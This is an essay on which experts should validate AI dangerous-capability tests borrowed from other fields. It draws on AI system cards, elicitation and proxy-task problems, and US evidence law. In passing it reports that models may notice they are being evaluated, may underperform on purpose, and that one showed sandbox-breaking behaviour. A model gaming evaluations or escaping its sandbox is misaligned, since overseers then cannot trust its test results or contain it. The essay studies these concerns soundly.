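# Which experts should validate AI dangerous-capability evaluations borrowed from other fields

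## What are borrowed tests of dangerous AI capabilities, and what does validating them involve?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. Many of the methods come from older fields, including psychophysics, which studies how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and security testing, where hired attackers look for weaknesses before real attackers find them. Evaluators also adapted medicine's controlled trial into the "uplift trial", which compares people working with and without an AI model's help. A method that works in its original field may fail on a language model, so someone has to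 judge whether the borrowed test still shows what its users think it shows, and there is disagreement about which experts should do this.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests behind the release, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It meets the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

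Part of the evidence on CB-1 came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a multiple-choice exam whose questions include images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The company treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It chose protections on that basis, including real-time conversation filters and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same judgment and the same expanded biological safeguards.

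Other developers similarly tie tests to decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of its evaluations by the threshold they inform, "High" or "Critical". According to a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, and applied its strongest safeguards so far. Legislators have begun to use test scores too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks (standard test sets) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

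### Source, borrowing and deploying fields

Three groups might claim a say over a borrowed test, and the infrared thermometer illustrates each. The *source field* is the discipline that developed the method, here the physicists and engineers who worked out how to read an object's temperature from the radiation it gives off. The *borrowing field* is the community that adapts the method to a new subject, here the medical researchers who used it to look for fever. The *deploying field* is the people who run the adapted test or act on its results, such as airport staff who point the device at travellers' foreheads during an epidemic and decide who may board.

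For AI, the borrowing field is the people who design evaluations, and the deploying field is the companies, institutes and regulators that run or rely on them. These are often the same people. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house, reported which scores it would consider notable, and then decided what the results meant for release. Outsiders also take part. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluator METR tested the next version before its release. But METR and the institute also design AI evaluations, so they belong to the borrowing field too.

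When one group adapts a test and another has to rely on it, the second group has a reason to demand proof that the adaptation works. A company that does both loses this check and must demand the proof of itself. Courts have met a related problem with borrowed forensic methods. Under the American rule of general acceptance, a judge asks whether the field a method belongs to accepts it, but a borrowed method arguably belongs to more than one field.

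### What "valid" means

Specialists in educational and psychological testing mostly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Salaudeen and colleagues apply this definition to AI and quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People often treat validity as a property of the test itself instead. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists and officials, does roughly this when it defines validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure.

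Their example is an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. It is weak evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test. Both claims rest on the same score, but the second goes further beyond what the score measures and so needs more evidence.

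Who should validate a borrowed test depends on how validity is defined. If validity belongs to an interpretation and use of the test, each new *context of use* (what the test is for, on what subjects, under what conditions) needs its own evidence, and the test's inventors may know little about that context. If validity were a property of the test itself, the inventors could establish it once for everyone. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that some theorists reject the use-based view, but it is more helpful for borrowed tests because borrowing changes the subject and the purpose, even if the test's name and format stay much the same.

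People can also use a score for a purpose its producers did not intend. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access, to judge whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR said it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's card for the model then described external testing as "consistent with" its determination on AI research capabilities. That description is not improper, but concluding from the testing that the model is below the threshold would need a justification that METR did not set out to give.

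It also helps to know beforehand which result would change the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (as thezvi) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have met the threshold. Without an answer, it is hard to say what the scores are evidence for.

### Kinds of validity, and reliability

Testing specialists distinguish several kinds of validity, which a driving test can illustrate. *Content validity* is how well the test covers the relevant skills. A test held only on quiet streets leaves out motorway driving. *Construct validity* is whether the score reflects the abstract quality examiners care about, here safe driving, or something else, such as steady nerves in front of an examiner. *Criterion validity* is whether the score agrees with an outside measure, such as whether people who pass with high marks have fewer crashes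 later. *External validity* is whether the result holds in other conditions, such as snow in a strange city when the test took place on a dry morning in the driver's home town.

Dangerous-capability evaluations have problems with all four. The CB-1 threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's three automated tests for it all concern viruses. For chemistry, the company relied on human experts who probed the model, which partly fills this gap in content. There is also a subtler construct problem, because answering virology exam questions is evidently different from being as useful as a virologist. Mythos 5.1 more than doubled the experts' average on the VCT, but the biology experts who worked with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, one step below what they would expect from consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

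Criterion evidence is nearly impossible to obtain for biological weapons, because the natural comparison would be a record of real attacks with and without the model. On external validity, Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. More broadly, Song and colleagues judged that existing AI benchmarks and audits often have weak construct and external validity.

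*Reliability* is whether a test gives the same result when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning is reliable but still wrong. Anthropic reports two signs that its own tests are less than perfectly reliable. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. And when the company updated its version of the VCT, the order of two older models flipped. Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new version but trailed it by 0.56 to 0.59 on the old one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for CB-1. That seems fair because both models scored far above the experts' 0.221, but it would not be fair for a model close to that score. A statistician could spot either discrepancy without knowing virology.

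### Three questions for different experts

Validating a borrowed test means checking whether its underlying principle holds, whether that principle still holds for the new subject and purpose, and whether the testers carried out the test properly.

With the forehead thermometer, a different person can check each of these. A physicist can say whether infrared radiation reveals the temperature of a surface. A physician can say whether forehead temperature tracks fever in a traveller who has just come in from the cold. A technician or supervisor can check that the guard held the device at the right distance and that its calibration was up to date, which takes no degree in physics or medicine. Even if the physics were sound and the guards careful, the thermometer would still miss a feverish traveller with cold skin.

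The work of validating the VCT divides in a similar way. Virologists and exam specialists can use human candidates to check whether the questions separate people who know the subject from people who do not. It is much less clear whether a high score means the same thing for a language model, which has absorbed far more text than any student and has never done lab work, and neither group has obvious authority to decide. The soundness of a given run depends on details such as the model's settings and refusals, which AI engineers probably know best.

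### Elicitation and proxy tasks

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the usual procedure for these tests in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Evaluators first identify the routes by which a system could cause harm. They then design *proxy tasks*, which are safe stand-ins for those routes, and try to get the model to perform them. The effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, is called *elicitation*. If the model succeeds, the evaluators trigger some action, such as withholding the model. The proxy tasks and the elicitation tend to change most when evaluators take a method made for people and apply it to a model.

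A model's score can depend heavily on elicitation, meaning what the evaluators do to draw out its abilities. In a school exam, elicitation mostly requires a quiet room and a pupil who wants to pass. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from when models were much weaker. On a security benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. Project Naptime then placed the same model in a better scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and organises the model's steps. With that scaffold, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

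Safety training complicates testing in a way that has no real counterpart in tests of humans. Refusals lowered the scores of Mythos 5.1 on several biology tests, so for those tests Anthropic used scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, which still refused occasionally. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of one model with different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused tasks about evading the checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A score of zero from the updated variant would be a good sign about the safeguards but wouldn't measure what the model can do.

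Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK AI Security Institute likewise stressed that its results show minimum capabilities, even though GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts.

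When a model fails a test, someone can always object that a different evaluator could have got more out of it. How much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger is human misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than plausible attackers could, and access to versions without safety training may help them do so. If the danger is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to find the limit of what it can do, and it might also underperform on purpose.

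Proxy tasks raise a different problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an example from OpenAI, in which evaluators at Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory, as a substitute for work on harmful organisms in a real one. Barnett and Thiergart observe that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without also being able to do the proxy. A single unforeseen way to do the dangerous task without that ability would invalidate the inference. Success is alarming only if the proxy requires most of what the real task requires.

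Anthropic uses SecureBio's "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion" test, which scores designs for DNA fragments that would slip past the checks of gene-synthesis companies and then assemble into a virus. Anthropic found that the automatic grading may reject approaches that could work and may pass designs that would not yield a functioning virus. Recognizing these errors requires knowing how viruses assemble, because they can't be detected from the score alone. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens, but Anthropic is not confident that differences on this test reflect real-world success, and it intends to drop the test.

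Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions. Evaluations of existing models assume that evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm, that the proxies are good measures of the dangerous tasks, and that evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities. They think these assumptions may be justifiable for misuse by people, given enough knowledge of the domain. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting autonomously, which may find routes to harm that no human thought of. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for example that a milder "precursor" capability appears before the dangerous one, early enough for testers to notice it.

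Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They also think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so this rule would probably stop much frontier work immediately. Many readers will object to that, but the list of assumptions is useful even to them, because an expert would have to vouch for each item. Barnett and Thiergart want "third party experts" to review the justifications, but don't specify which discipline those experts should come from.

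## How do courts decide which field's acceptance counts?

The rule of general acceptance began with a murder appeal in Washington, D.C., in 1923. The defendant, James Frye, wanted the jury to hear the result of a "systolic blood pressure deception test", a forerunner of the polygraph. His expert, William Moulton Marston, had experimented with the method as a graduate student at Harvard, according to *The Limits of the Polygraph* in Issues in Science and Technology. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify, and also rejected the defence's offer to run the test in front of the jury.

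Writing for the appeals court in *Frye v. United States*, Van Orsdel (1923) set out the theory behind a blood-pressure test for lying. On this theory, telling the truth takes no effort, while lying takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. Fear of the examination raises it too, but that rise is largest at the start and then fades, whereas a liar's blood pressure keeps climbing as the questions approach what the liar wants to hide. The test was itself borrowed, since it applied a medical measurement to lying.

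The appeals court agreed with the trial judge. It accepted that experts may draw conclusions from a well-recognised scientific principle, but held that the principle must first have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". It found that the deception test did not yet have that standing among "physiological and psychological authorities".

The *Frye* court did not explain why it chose those two fields. Majmudar (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, notes that the opinion ran to two pages and cited no other authority. The choice is easy to defend, because the theory made one claim about the body (nervous impulses raise blood pressure) and one about the mind (lying takes effort and telling the truth does not). But the court referred to a single "particular field" and then named two. In *United States v. DeBetham* (1972), another polygraph case, the federal trial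 court for the Southern District of California pointed out that the *Frye* court had named the sciences whose approval the test needed. The *Frye* court left no method for choosing the relevant sciences for later techniques.

### Why the choice can settle the result

Suppose a judge decides that the polygraph belongs to the field of polygraph examination and asks examiners whether they accept it. Nearly all of them will presumably say yes, because people who think a technique is worthless seldom make a career of it. If the judge instead asks physiologists and psychologists about the same machine and the same evidence, they may well say no.

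Conversely, a party that wants to keep a technique out can define the field so broadly that most members have never studied the technique. They don't reject it, but they can hardly be said to accept it either, so it fails for lack of support.

American courts faced this problem in the 1970s with voiceprints. A spectrograph turns a recorded voice into a picture of its sound frequencies over time, called a spectrogram, and an examiner compares it with one made from a known speaker. Some appeals courts admitted this evidence and others excluded it. Courts could find general acceptance more easily if they counted only the people who worked with spectrograms than if they looked to a wider group of scientists.

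### Voiceprints in California

California's courts changed their position on voiceprint evidence more than once. In *People v. King* (1968), a voiceprint expert's opinion was the only evidence that the voice on a tape was the defendant's. The California Court of Appeal treated general acceptance as mainly a question of fact for the trial judge and held the voiceprint inadmissible on the evidence before it. Gardner (1973), writing for another panel of the same court, reconsidered the technique after four more years of research. Later that decade, a trial judge relied on Gardner's ruling in the extortion case of Robert Kelly, whom police officer Ernest Nash had identified from recordings of two threatening phone calls.

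The judge first treated the 1973 ruling as settling the matter, then reconsidered and required evidence of general acceptance. The prosecution called Nash, who testified, according to the Supreme Court of California, that people who were familiar with voice identification analysis and used it considered it reliable. No other expert testified for either side, and the judge admitted the identification.

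Richardson (1976), in *People v. Kelly*, wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that reversed the conviction. The court doubted that one witness could ever speak for an entire scientific community, and thought a judge should ideally hear from a cross-section of it, including people who opposed the technique. Nash, the witness in this case, was a particularly weak choice. Quimbee's *People v. Kelly*, a summary for law students, describes Nash as an experienced voiceprint technician who had long promoted the method. That experience qualified Nash to compare voiceprints but not to report what scientists thought of the method, and a promoter has an obvious interest in the answer.

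In AI evaluation terms, Nash came from the deploying field. The court would not let such people certify their own technique, though it did not dismiss their knowledge.

In *People v. Leahy*, a later California ruling about a roadside eye test, Lucas (1994) restated and kept the *Kelly* rule, and explained the reasons for deferring to scientists. Under the rule, the people best qualified to assess a technique have the deciding voice. The rule also ensures that at least a small reserve of experts can examine the technique critically in any given case. Different courts will tend to reach the same result, because they all look for the same consensus. The rule is also conservative, which the court considered a virtue because jurors tend to give considerable weight to scientific evidence from witnesses with impressive credentials, even when the science is still experimental.

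If only the promoters of a technique, such as a borrowed test, understand it well enough to discuss it, nobody else can find its faults, and their agreement is weak evidence that it works. Requiring wider acceptance means that some outsiders must have studied the technique before a court relies on it.

*Kelly* is less clear about who the scientists are. The court gave the decision to "members of the scientific community from which the new method emerges". For a borrowed method, this phrase supports two readings, which can lead to opposite results. It seems to mean the source field, but it could also mean the people who adapted the method, since no one used it for this purpose before them. Voiceprint analysis, for example, emerges from acoustics if "method" means the spectrograph, and from voice identification if it means the comparison of speakers.

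Under *Kelly*, the side offering evidence from a new technique has to show three things:

1. The method is reliable, which means that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.
2. The witness who testifies to this is properly qualified as an expert on the subject.
3. The people who ran the test followed correct scientific procedures in the particular case.

The first and third requirements roughly match two of the questions about the forehead thermometer, whether the principle holds and whether the guard used the device properly. No requirement separately covers the other question, whether the principle still holds for a new subject and purpose. A court can address it under the first requirement by asking whether scientists accept the method *for this use*. If the court doesn't ask this, it may accept the method in a new field because of its reputation in the old one.

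A court that asks the wrong experts can also lead many later courts to repeat its mistake. In *People v. Venegas*, the Supreme Court of California explained that once a published appellate decision has upheld a technique as generally accepted, later trial courts follow it unless someone shows that prevailing scientific opinion has materially changed. This saves everyone from arguing about the same technique in every trial.

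### Judges as gatekeepers

Federal courts took a different approach in 1993. Two children with serious birth defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none of the studies found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, chemical similarities between Bendectin and other substances, and unpublished reanalyses of the patient data.

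The trial court applied general acceptance and ruled for the company. It held that, given the large body of epidemiology (studies of disease in human populations), an opinion without an epidemiological basis could not establish that the drug caused the defects. In effect, the court was again choosing a field, because the families' experts used methods that are routine in toxicology and pharmacology, but it judged their conclusions by the standards of epidemiologists. That choice may well have been right, since the question was about human beings and there was plenty of human data, but the court could not have justified it by general acceptance alone.

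In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, the trial judge must make sure that scientific evidence is relevant and reliable. Justice Harry Blackmun listed considerations for judges but said they were not a checklist. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, whether it has gone through peer review and publication, how often it produces errors, what standards control its operation, and whether a relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

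Acceptance thus became one consideration among several. Blackmun, quoting an earlier appeals decision, wrote that an assessment of reliability "does not require, although it does permit" the judge to identify a relevant scientific community. A judge who finds good tests and a low error rate can admit the evidence without deciding which field the technique belongs to. But a judge may be sceptical of a known technique with only minimal support.

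For borrowed tests, the more useful part of *Daubert* is probably the idea of "fit", which is that a method that is scientifically valid for one purpose is not necessarily valid for another. In Blackmun's example, astronomy can show whether a certain night was dark, which helps if darkness is at issue, but without further evidence it can't show that a full moon made someone likely to behave irrationally. Astronomers' endorsement of the lunar calendar wouldn't help with the claim about behavior. The testing specialists' definition of validity, which is based on how a test is used, leads to much the same conclusion.

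The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warned that accurate results under some conditions do not justify confidence in situations or populations where nobody has measured accuracy. It called the problem especially serious for security screening, because researchers cannot easily run systematic tests on spies and terrorists. A sound study of suspects questioned about a known crime would not show how well the polygraph picks out a spy among employees. Evaluators have much the same difficulty finding out whether an AI model would help a real weapon-maker.

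Six years later the Court extended the judge's role to experts who are not scientists. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a fatal accident after a minivan's tyre blew out. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years' experience at Michelin. Carlson looked for four visible signs that someone had overloaded or underinflated the tyre. If he found fewer than two to a significant degree, and saw no evidence of a rarer cause, he concluded that a defect must have caused the blowout. The tyre was old and worn and had badly repaired punctures. It also showed some of the four signs to a limited degree, but Carlson thought these signs were too slight to count.

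The trial judge conceded that visual inspection might be widely accepted for some purposes, but doubted how Carlson inferred the cause from the inspection. The Supreme Court found that doubt reasonable, so acceptance of the general method did not cover the specific inference Carlson drew from it.

Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion also notes that a field's acceptance of its own principles doesn't show that they are reliable. Astrologers, for example, generally accept the principles of astrology. A judge therefore has to decide whether a field deserves consideration before giving weight to its acceptance, and the field's own members can't settle that.

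The question of the relevant community still arises under *Kumho Tire*. Breyer required an expert to show in court the same "intellectual rigor" as an expert in "the relevant field". A judge may ask whether other engineers accept an engineer's experience-based method. A judge may even ask whether a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff has preparation that others in the field would recognise as adequate. Peer review raises the question too, since somebody has to decide who the peers are. Federal judges can avoid formally naming a community, but most of the criteria they use depend on one.

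### Objections to both approaches

The obvious objection to general acceptance is that judges end up counting experts instead of weighing evidence. A majority can be wrong or, as with the polygraph examiners, have an interest in the outcome. Defenders can answer that judges need not count everyone equally, since *Kelly* already points toward consulting a cross-section that includes critics and distrusting a lone promoter. That answer deals fairly well with self-interest, but less well with a technique that several independent fields each know only in part, because no cross-section of any one field would understand the whole technique.

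Another common objection is that acceptance takes time. Majmudar describes the concern that injured people could lose their cases because they sued before the science was accepted. The California court would reply that the rule is meant to be cautious, especially where a person may go to prison. Both positions seem reasonable for the cases their holders have in mind. The rule protects the defendant when the prosecution has to wait for better science, but it protects the company being sued when a plaintiff has to wait. It can also work against a criminal defendant, as in Frye, where the defendant was the one trying to get evidence admitted.

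This problem remains under *Daubert*. Blackmun conceded that a judge acting as gatekeeper will sometimes keep genuine insights from a jury. He defended this by arguing that scientists can revise their conclusions indefinitely, while courts have to resolve disputes finally and quickly.

The main criticism of *Daubert* came from Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who agreed that the *Frye* test was gone but objected to the general advice that followed. Large parts of the 22 briefs filed by outside groups dealt with scientific method and peer review, which he called matters far from the expertise of judges. He said he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability" (whether a test could prove it wrong), and suspected that some other federal judges wouldn't know either. He did not think the rule obliged or authorised judges to become "amateur scientists".

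Blackmun was confident that judges could assess scientific validity. He noted that opposing lawyers can cross-examine an expert and present contrary evidence, and that a judge can appoint an independent expert. But to appoint one, the judge must first choose a discipline, a choice that *Daubert* had seemed to make optional.

Still, Rehnquist's objection also applies to general acceptance. To defer to the right scientists, a judge has to know what a technique depends on. A judge who did not know that the deception test involved claims about both the body and the mind could not have chosen physiologists and psychologists. Deference leaves judges with less science to do, but most of what remains is in choosing the community, where it is easier to overlook.

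The two approaches also differ in consistency. When the Bendectin case was before the federal appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski argued that a technique's reliability does not vary with the circumstances of each case, so appeals courts should decide it afresh rather than leave it to each trial judge. *Kumho Tire* instead gave trial judges broad latitude, even over how to investigate reliability, so two judges may reach different conclusions about the same technique without either making a legal error. Kozinski's premise holds for the principles behind a technique, such as the physics of a thermometer, but not for its uses. Those vary from case to case, and a borrowed test is by definition a new use.

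### Rule 702 today and the stalled Rule 707

In 2023 the federal judiciary amended Rule 702. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had treated the rule's requirements as questions of weight (how much the jury should believe an expert), when they were conditions for letting the jury hear the expert at all. The amended text makes explicit that the side offering the expert must persuade the judge that the requirements are more likely than not met. A judge who doubts that an expert applied a method reliably can't simply leave that doubt to the jury. But the amendment did not tell judges which scientists to listen to.

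Rule 702 also leaves a gap when no expert testifies. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No rule of evidence squarely prevents this. To fill the gap, the committee that Furman chairs proposed a new Rule 707, which would require AI output offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements.

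The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025 and drew considerable criticism. Most commentators thought its original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a lawyers' association feared the term would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others worried about the cost of technical experts for parties with little money.

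In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but declined to advance it. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The draft commentary suggests that judges check whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it and have access to it. It also warns of "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend.

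These are sensible questions for any borrowed test, and none depends on the consensus of a named discipline. But under the draft, the judge must still decide whether circumstances are "sufficiently similar".

Proposed Rule 707 seems unlikely to take effect soon, and may never do so. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At expert panels in Boston on 15 October, participants struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By 3 November, Overley described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules (*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026). Even if adopted, Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers as evidence. Current lawsuits against AI companies make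 it easier to imagine an expert testifying in federal court about a dangerous-capability evaluation, but that testimony would already fall under Rule 702.

Ontario is trying something similar in civil cases, with more emphasis on disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposals, describes rules that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent to the attorney general for approval. Parties would have to disclose the AI system they used, how its developers trained it and what prompts produced the evidence. Judges would keep their discretion to assess reliability. The Toronto Lawyers' Association said during consultation that existing rules and case law could already cover such evidence. Under the proposed rules, the other side could examine the disclosures, but it would still have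 to decide which field to look in and find an expert there who could say whether the training or the prompts undermined the result.

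## What happened when police borrowed an eye test from medicine?

When someone who has drunk enough alcohol looks to the side, their eyes drift slowly back towards the centre and then jerk outwards again. Doctors call this involuntary jerking *nystagmus*, or *horizontal gaze nystagmus* when it appears as a person looks left or right. Physicians and optometrists check for it in ordinary examinations because it can also be a sign of neurological disease, and American police check for it at the roadside to help decide whether a driver is drunk.

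The police eye test came from medicine and optometry. A small group of psychologists with federal funding turned the medical sign into a score, and the police used the resulting test. Courts in several states had to decide whose opinion of the test counted, and they reached different conclusions.

### From a clinical sign to a six-point score

In the 1970s, most states presumed that a driver was intoxicated at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10%. Drivers arrested for driving while intoxicated (DWI) averaged closer to 0.17%, according to *Alcohol-Impairment Tests for DWI Arrests*, so officers were probably letting many people over the limit drive on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, paid the Southern California Research Institute to find better roadside tests.

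Burns and Moskowitz (1977), in *Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, had ten police officers give six tests, including the eye test, to 238 people. Some had drunk alcohol and others a placebo, and their blood alcohol ranged from zero to 0.15%. The officers had to "arrest" anyone they believed was at 0.10% or above, and they were right in 76% of cases.

In the Illinois Supreme Court's *People v. McKown* (2010), Justice Garman described the eye test that police went on to use. The officer first asks about medical conditions and medication, then checks that the driver's pupils are the same size and that both eyes track an object equally well. Then the officer moves a pen or finger from side to side at eye level, about 12 to 15 inches from the driver's face, and looks for three clues in each eye:

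1. The eye can't follow the object smoothly.
2. The eye jerks distinctly when it has turned as far as it can to the side.
3. The jerking begins before the eye has turned 45 degrees.

Each clue scores one point per eye, so the maximum is six. Four or more is a fail.

Police were using a new method to look for an old sign. Joseph Citron, an ophthalmologist who testified in the Illinois case, said physicians don't perform the test the same way. Zenon Zuk, a physician who had done more than 7,000 medical evaluations of people arriving at a Los Angeles jail, agreed that the two versions differ but thought the police version was more methodical.

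### What the studies measured

The 76% figure describes the officers' decisions after all six tests, so it doesn't show how well the eye test works alone. Burns and Moskowitz recommended keeping three of the six: the eye test, walking a line and turning, and standing on one leg. Tharp, Burns and Moskowitz (1981), in *Development and Field Test of Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, then standardised how officers give and score these three. Officers in that study placed 81% of volunteers on the correct side of the 0.10% blood alcohol limit. But 32% of the people they judged to be over the limit were under it, a result that Cole and Nowaczyk (1994) highlighted in *Field Sobriety Tests*.

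Both figures can be true. Suppose officers test 100 people, of whom 35 are over the limit. They correctly flag 30 of the 35 and wrongly flag 14 of the other 65. They are right about 81 of the 100 people, but 14 of the 44 they flag (32%) are under the limit. An agency choosing a test may care most about the first figure, while a driver on trial after failing the test has more reason to care about the second.

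At the Illinois hearing, Steven Rubenzer, a forensic psychologist who testified for the defence, cited worse figures from a more recent study. Of the 26 people who failed the test, 20 had less than 0.08% alcohol in their blood, the limit by then. Rubenzer called this a false positive rate of 67%, but 20 out of 26 is 77%, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the percentage refers to some other group.

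Rubenzer also cited a 1981 finding that the agreement between officers, or "interrater reliability", was only 0.66. The court took this to mean that two officers who examined the same person agreed in two-thirds of cases. A reliability coefficient usually measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not the percentage of cases in which the raters agree. The figure is still a bad sign, because Rubenzer considered anything below 0.80 unreliable. But an optometrist or police officer would have no particular reason to notice the court's misreading.

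Arguably the most damaging evidence about false alarms came from the prosecution's own expert, Karl Citek, a professor of optometry. He conceded that the eyes may stop tracking smoothly at a blood alcohol level of 0.02%, and may jerk when turned fully to the side at 0.04%. Each clue scores one point per eye, so the two together give four points, enough to fail. A driver could therefore fail at half the legal limit, although Citek added that some people are intoxicated at that level.

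### Alcohol, the legal limit and impairment

Prosecutors might use a failed eye test to argue that a driver had drunk alcohol, was over the legal limit, or was less able to drive because of the alcohol. The evidence for the first claim is good. Experts on both sides in Illinois agreed that alcohol can cause this kind of nystagmus. They mostly argued about how easily an officer could tell it from nystagmus with other causes.

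According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *State v. Superior Court* (1986), Marcelline Burns, the research psychologist who had led the federal studies, testified that blood alcohol can be estimated by subtracting the angle at which the jerking starts, in degrees, from 50. The result is in hundredths of a percent, so jerking that starts at 40 degrees means 0.10%, the legal limit at the time. Jerking that starts at 45 degrees, the cut-off for the third clue, means only 0.05%. Officers at the roadside judge the angle by eye, and a five-degree error would change the estimate by 0.05 percentage points, half the legal limit.

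Zuk acknowledged that researchers had originally validated the test to estimate blood alcohol, not to measure impaired driving. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Joehnk* (1995), Burns testified that, of the three roadside tests, the eye test is the least affected by alcohol tolerance. Police find this useful because an experienced drinker may walk a line perfectly well and still have jerking eyes. For the same reason, though, the test is better evidence of drinking than of bad driving.

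### Arizona counts the scientists who took an interest

The Arizona case, which later courts call *Blake*, began when an officer stopped Frederick Blake's car for weaving within its lane. Blake's performance on the first three roadside tests was "fair", and the officer didn't think it justified an arrest. The officer concluded from the eye test that Blake was over the limit, and a breath test at the station read 0.163%.

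The Arizona court could admit the eye test at trial only if it met the *Frye* standard of general acceptance in the relevant scientific community, so the court had to decide who belonged to that community. The state proposed law enforcement agencies, highway safety agencies and behavioural psychologists. A public defender's office, in a brief supporting Blake, proposed neurologists, ophthalmologists, pharmacologists and criminalists (forensic scientists). It argued that a narrow field would leave other scientists no time to evaluate the test.

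The court mostly agreed with the state. It reasoned that a relevant community is often "self-selecting", because scientists with no interest in a new technique are unlikely to evaluate it, even if a court counts them as members. It saw no reason to include eye doctors, and chose behavioural psychology, highway safety and, "to a lesser extent", neurology and criminalistics.

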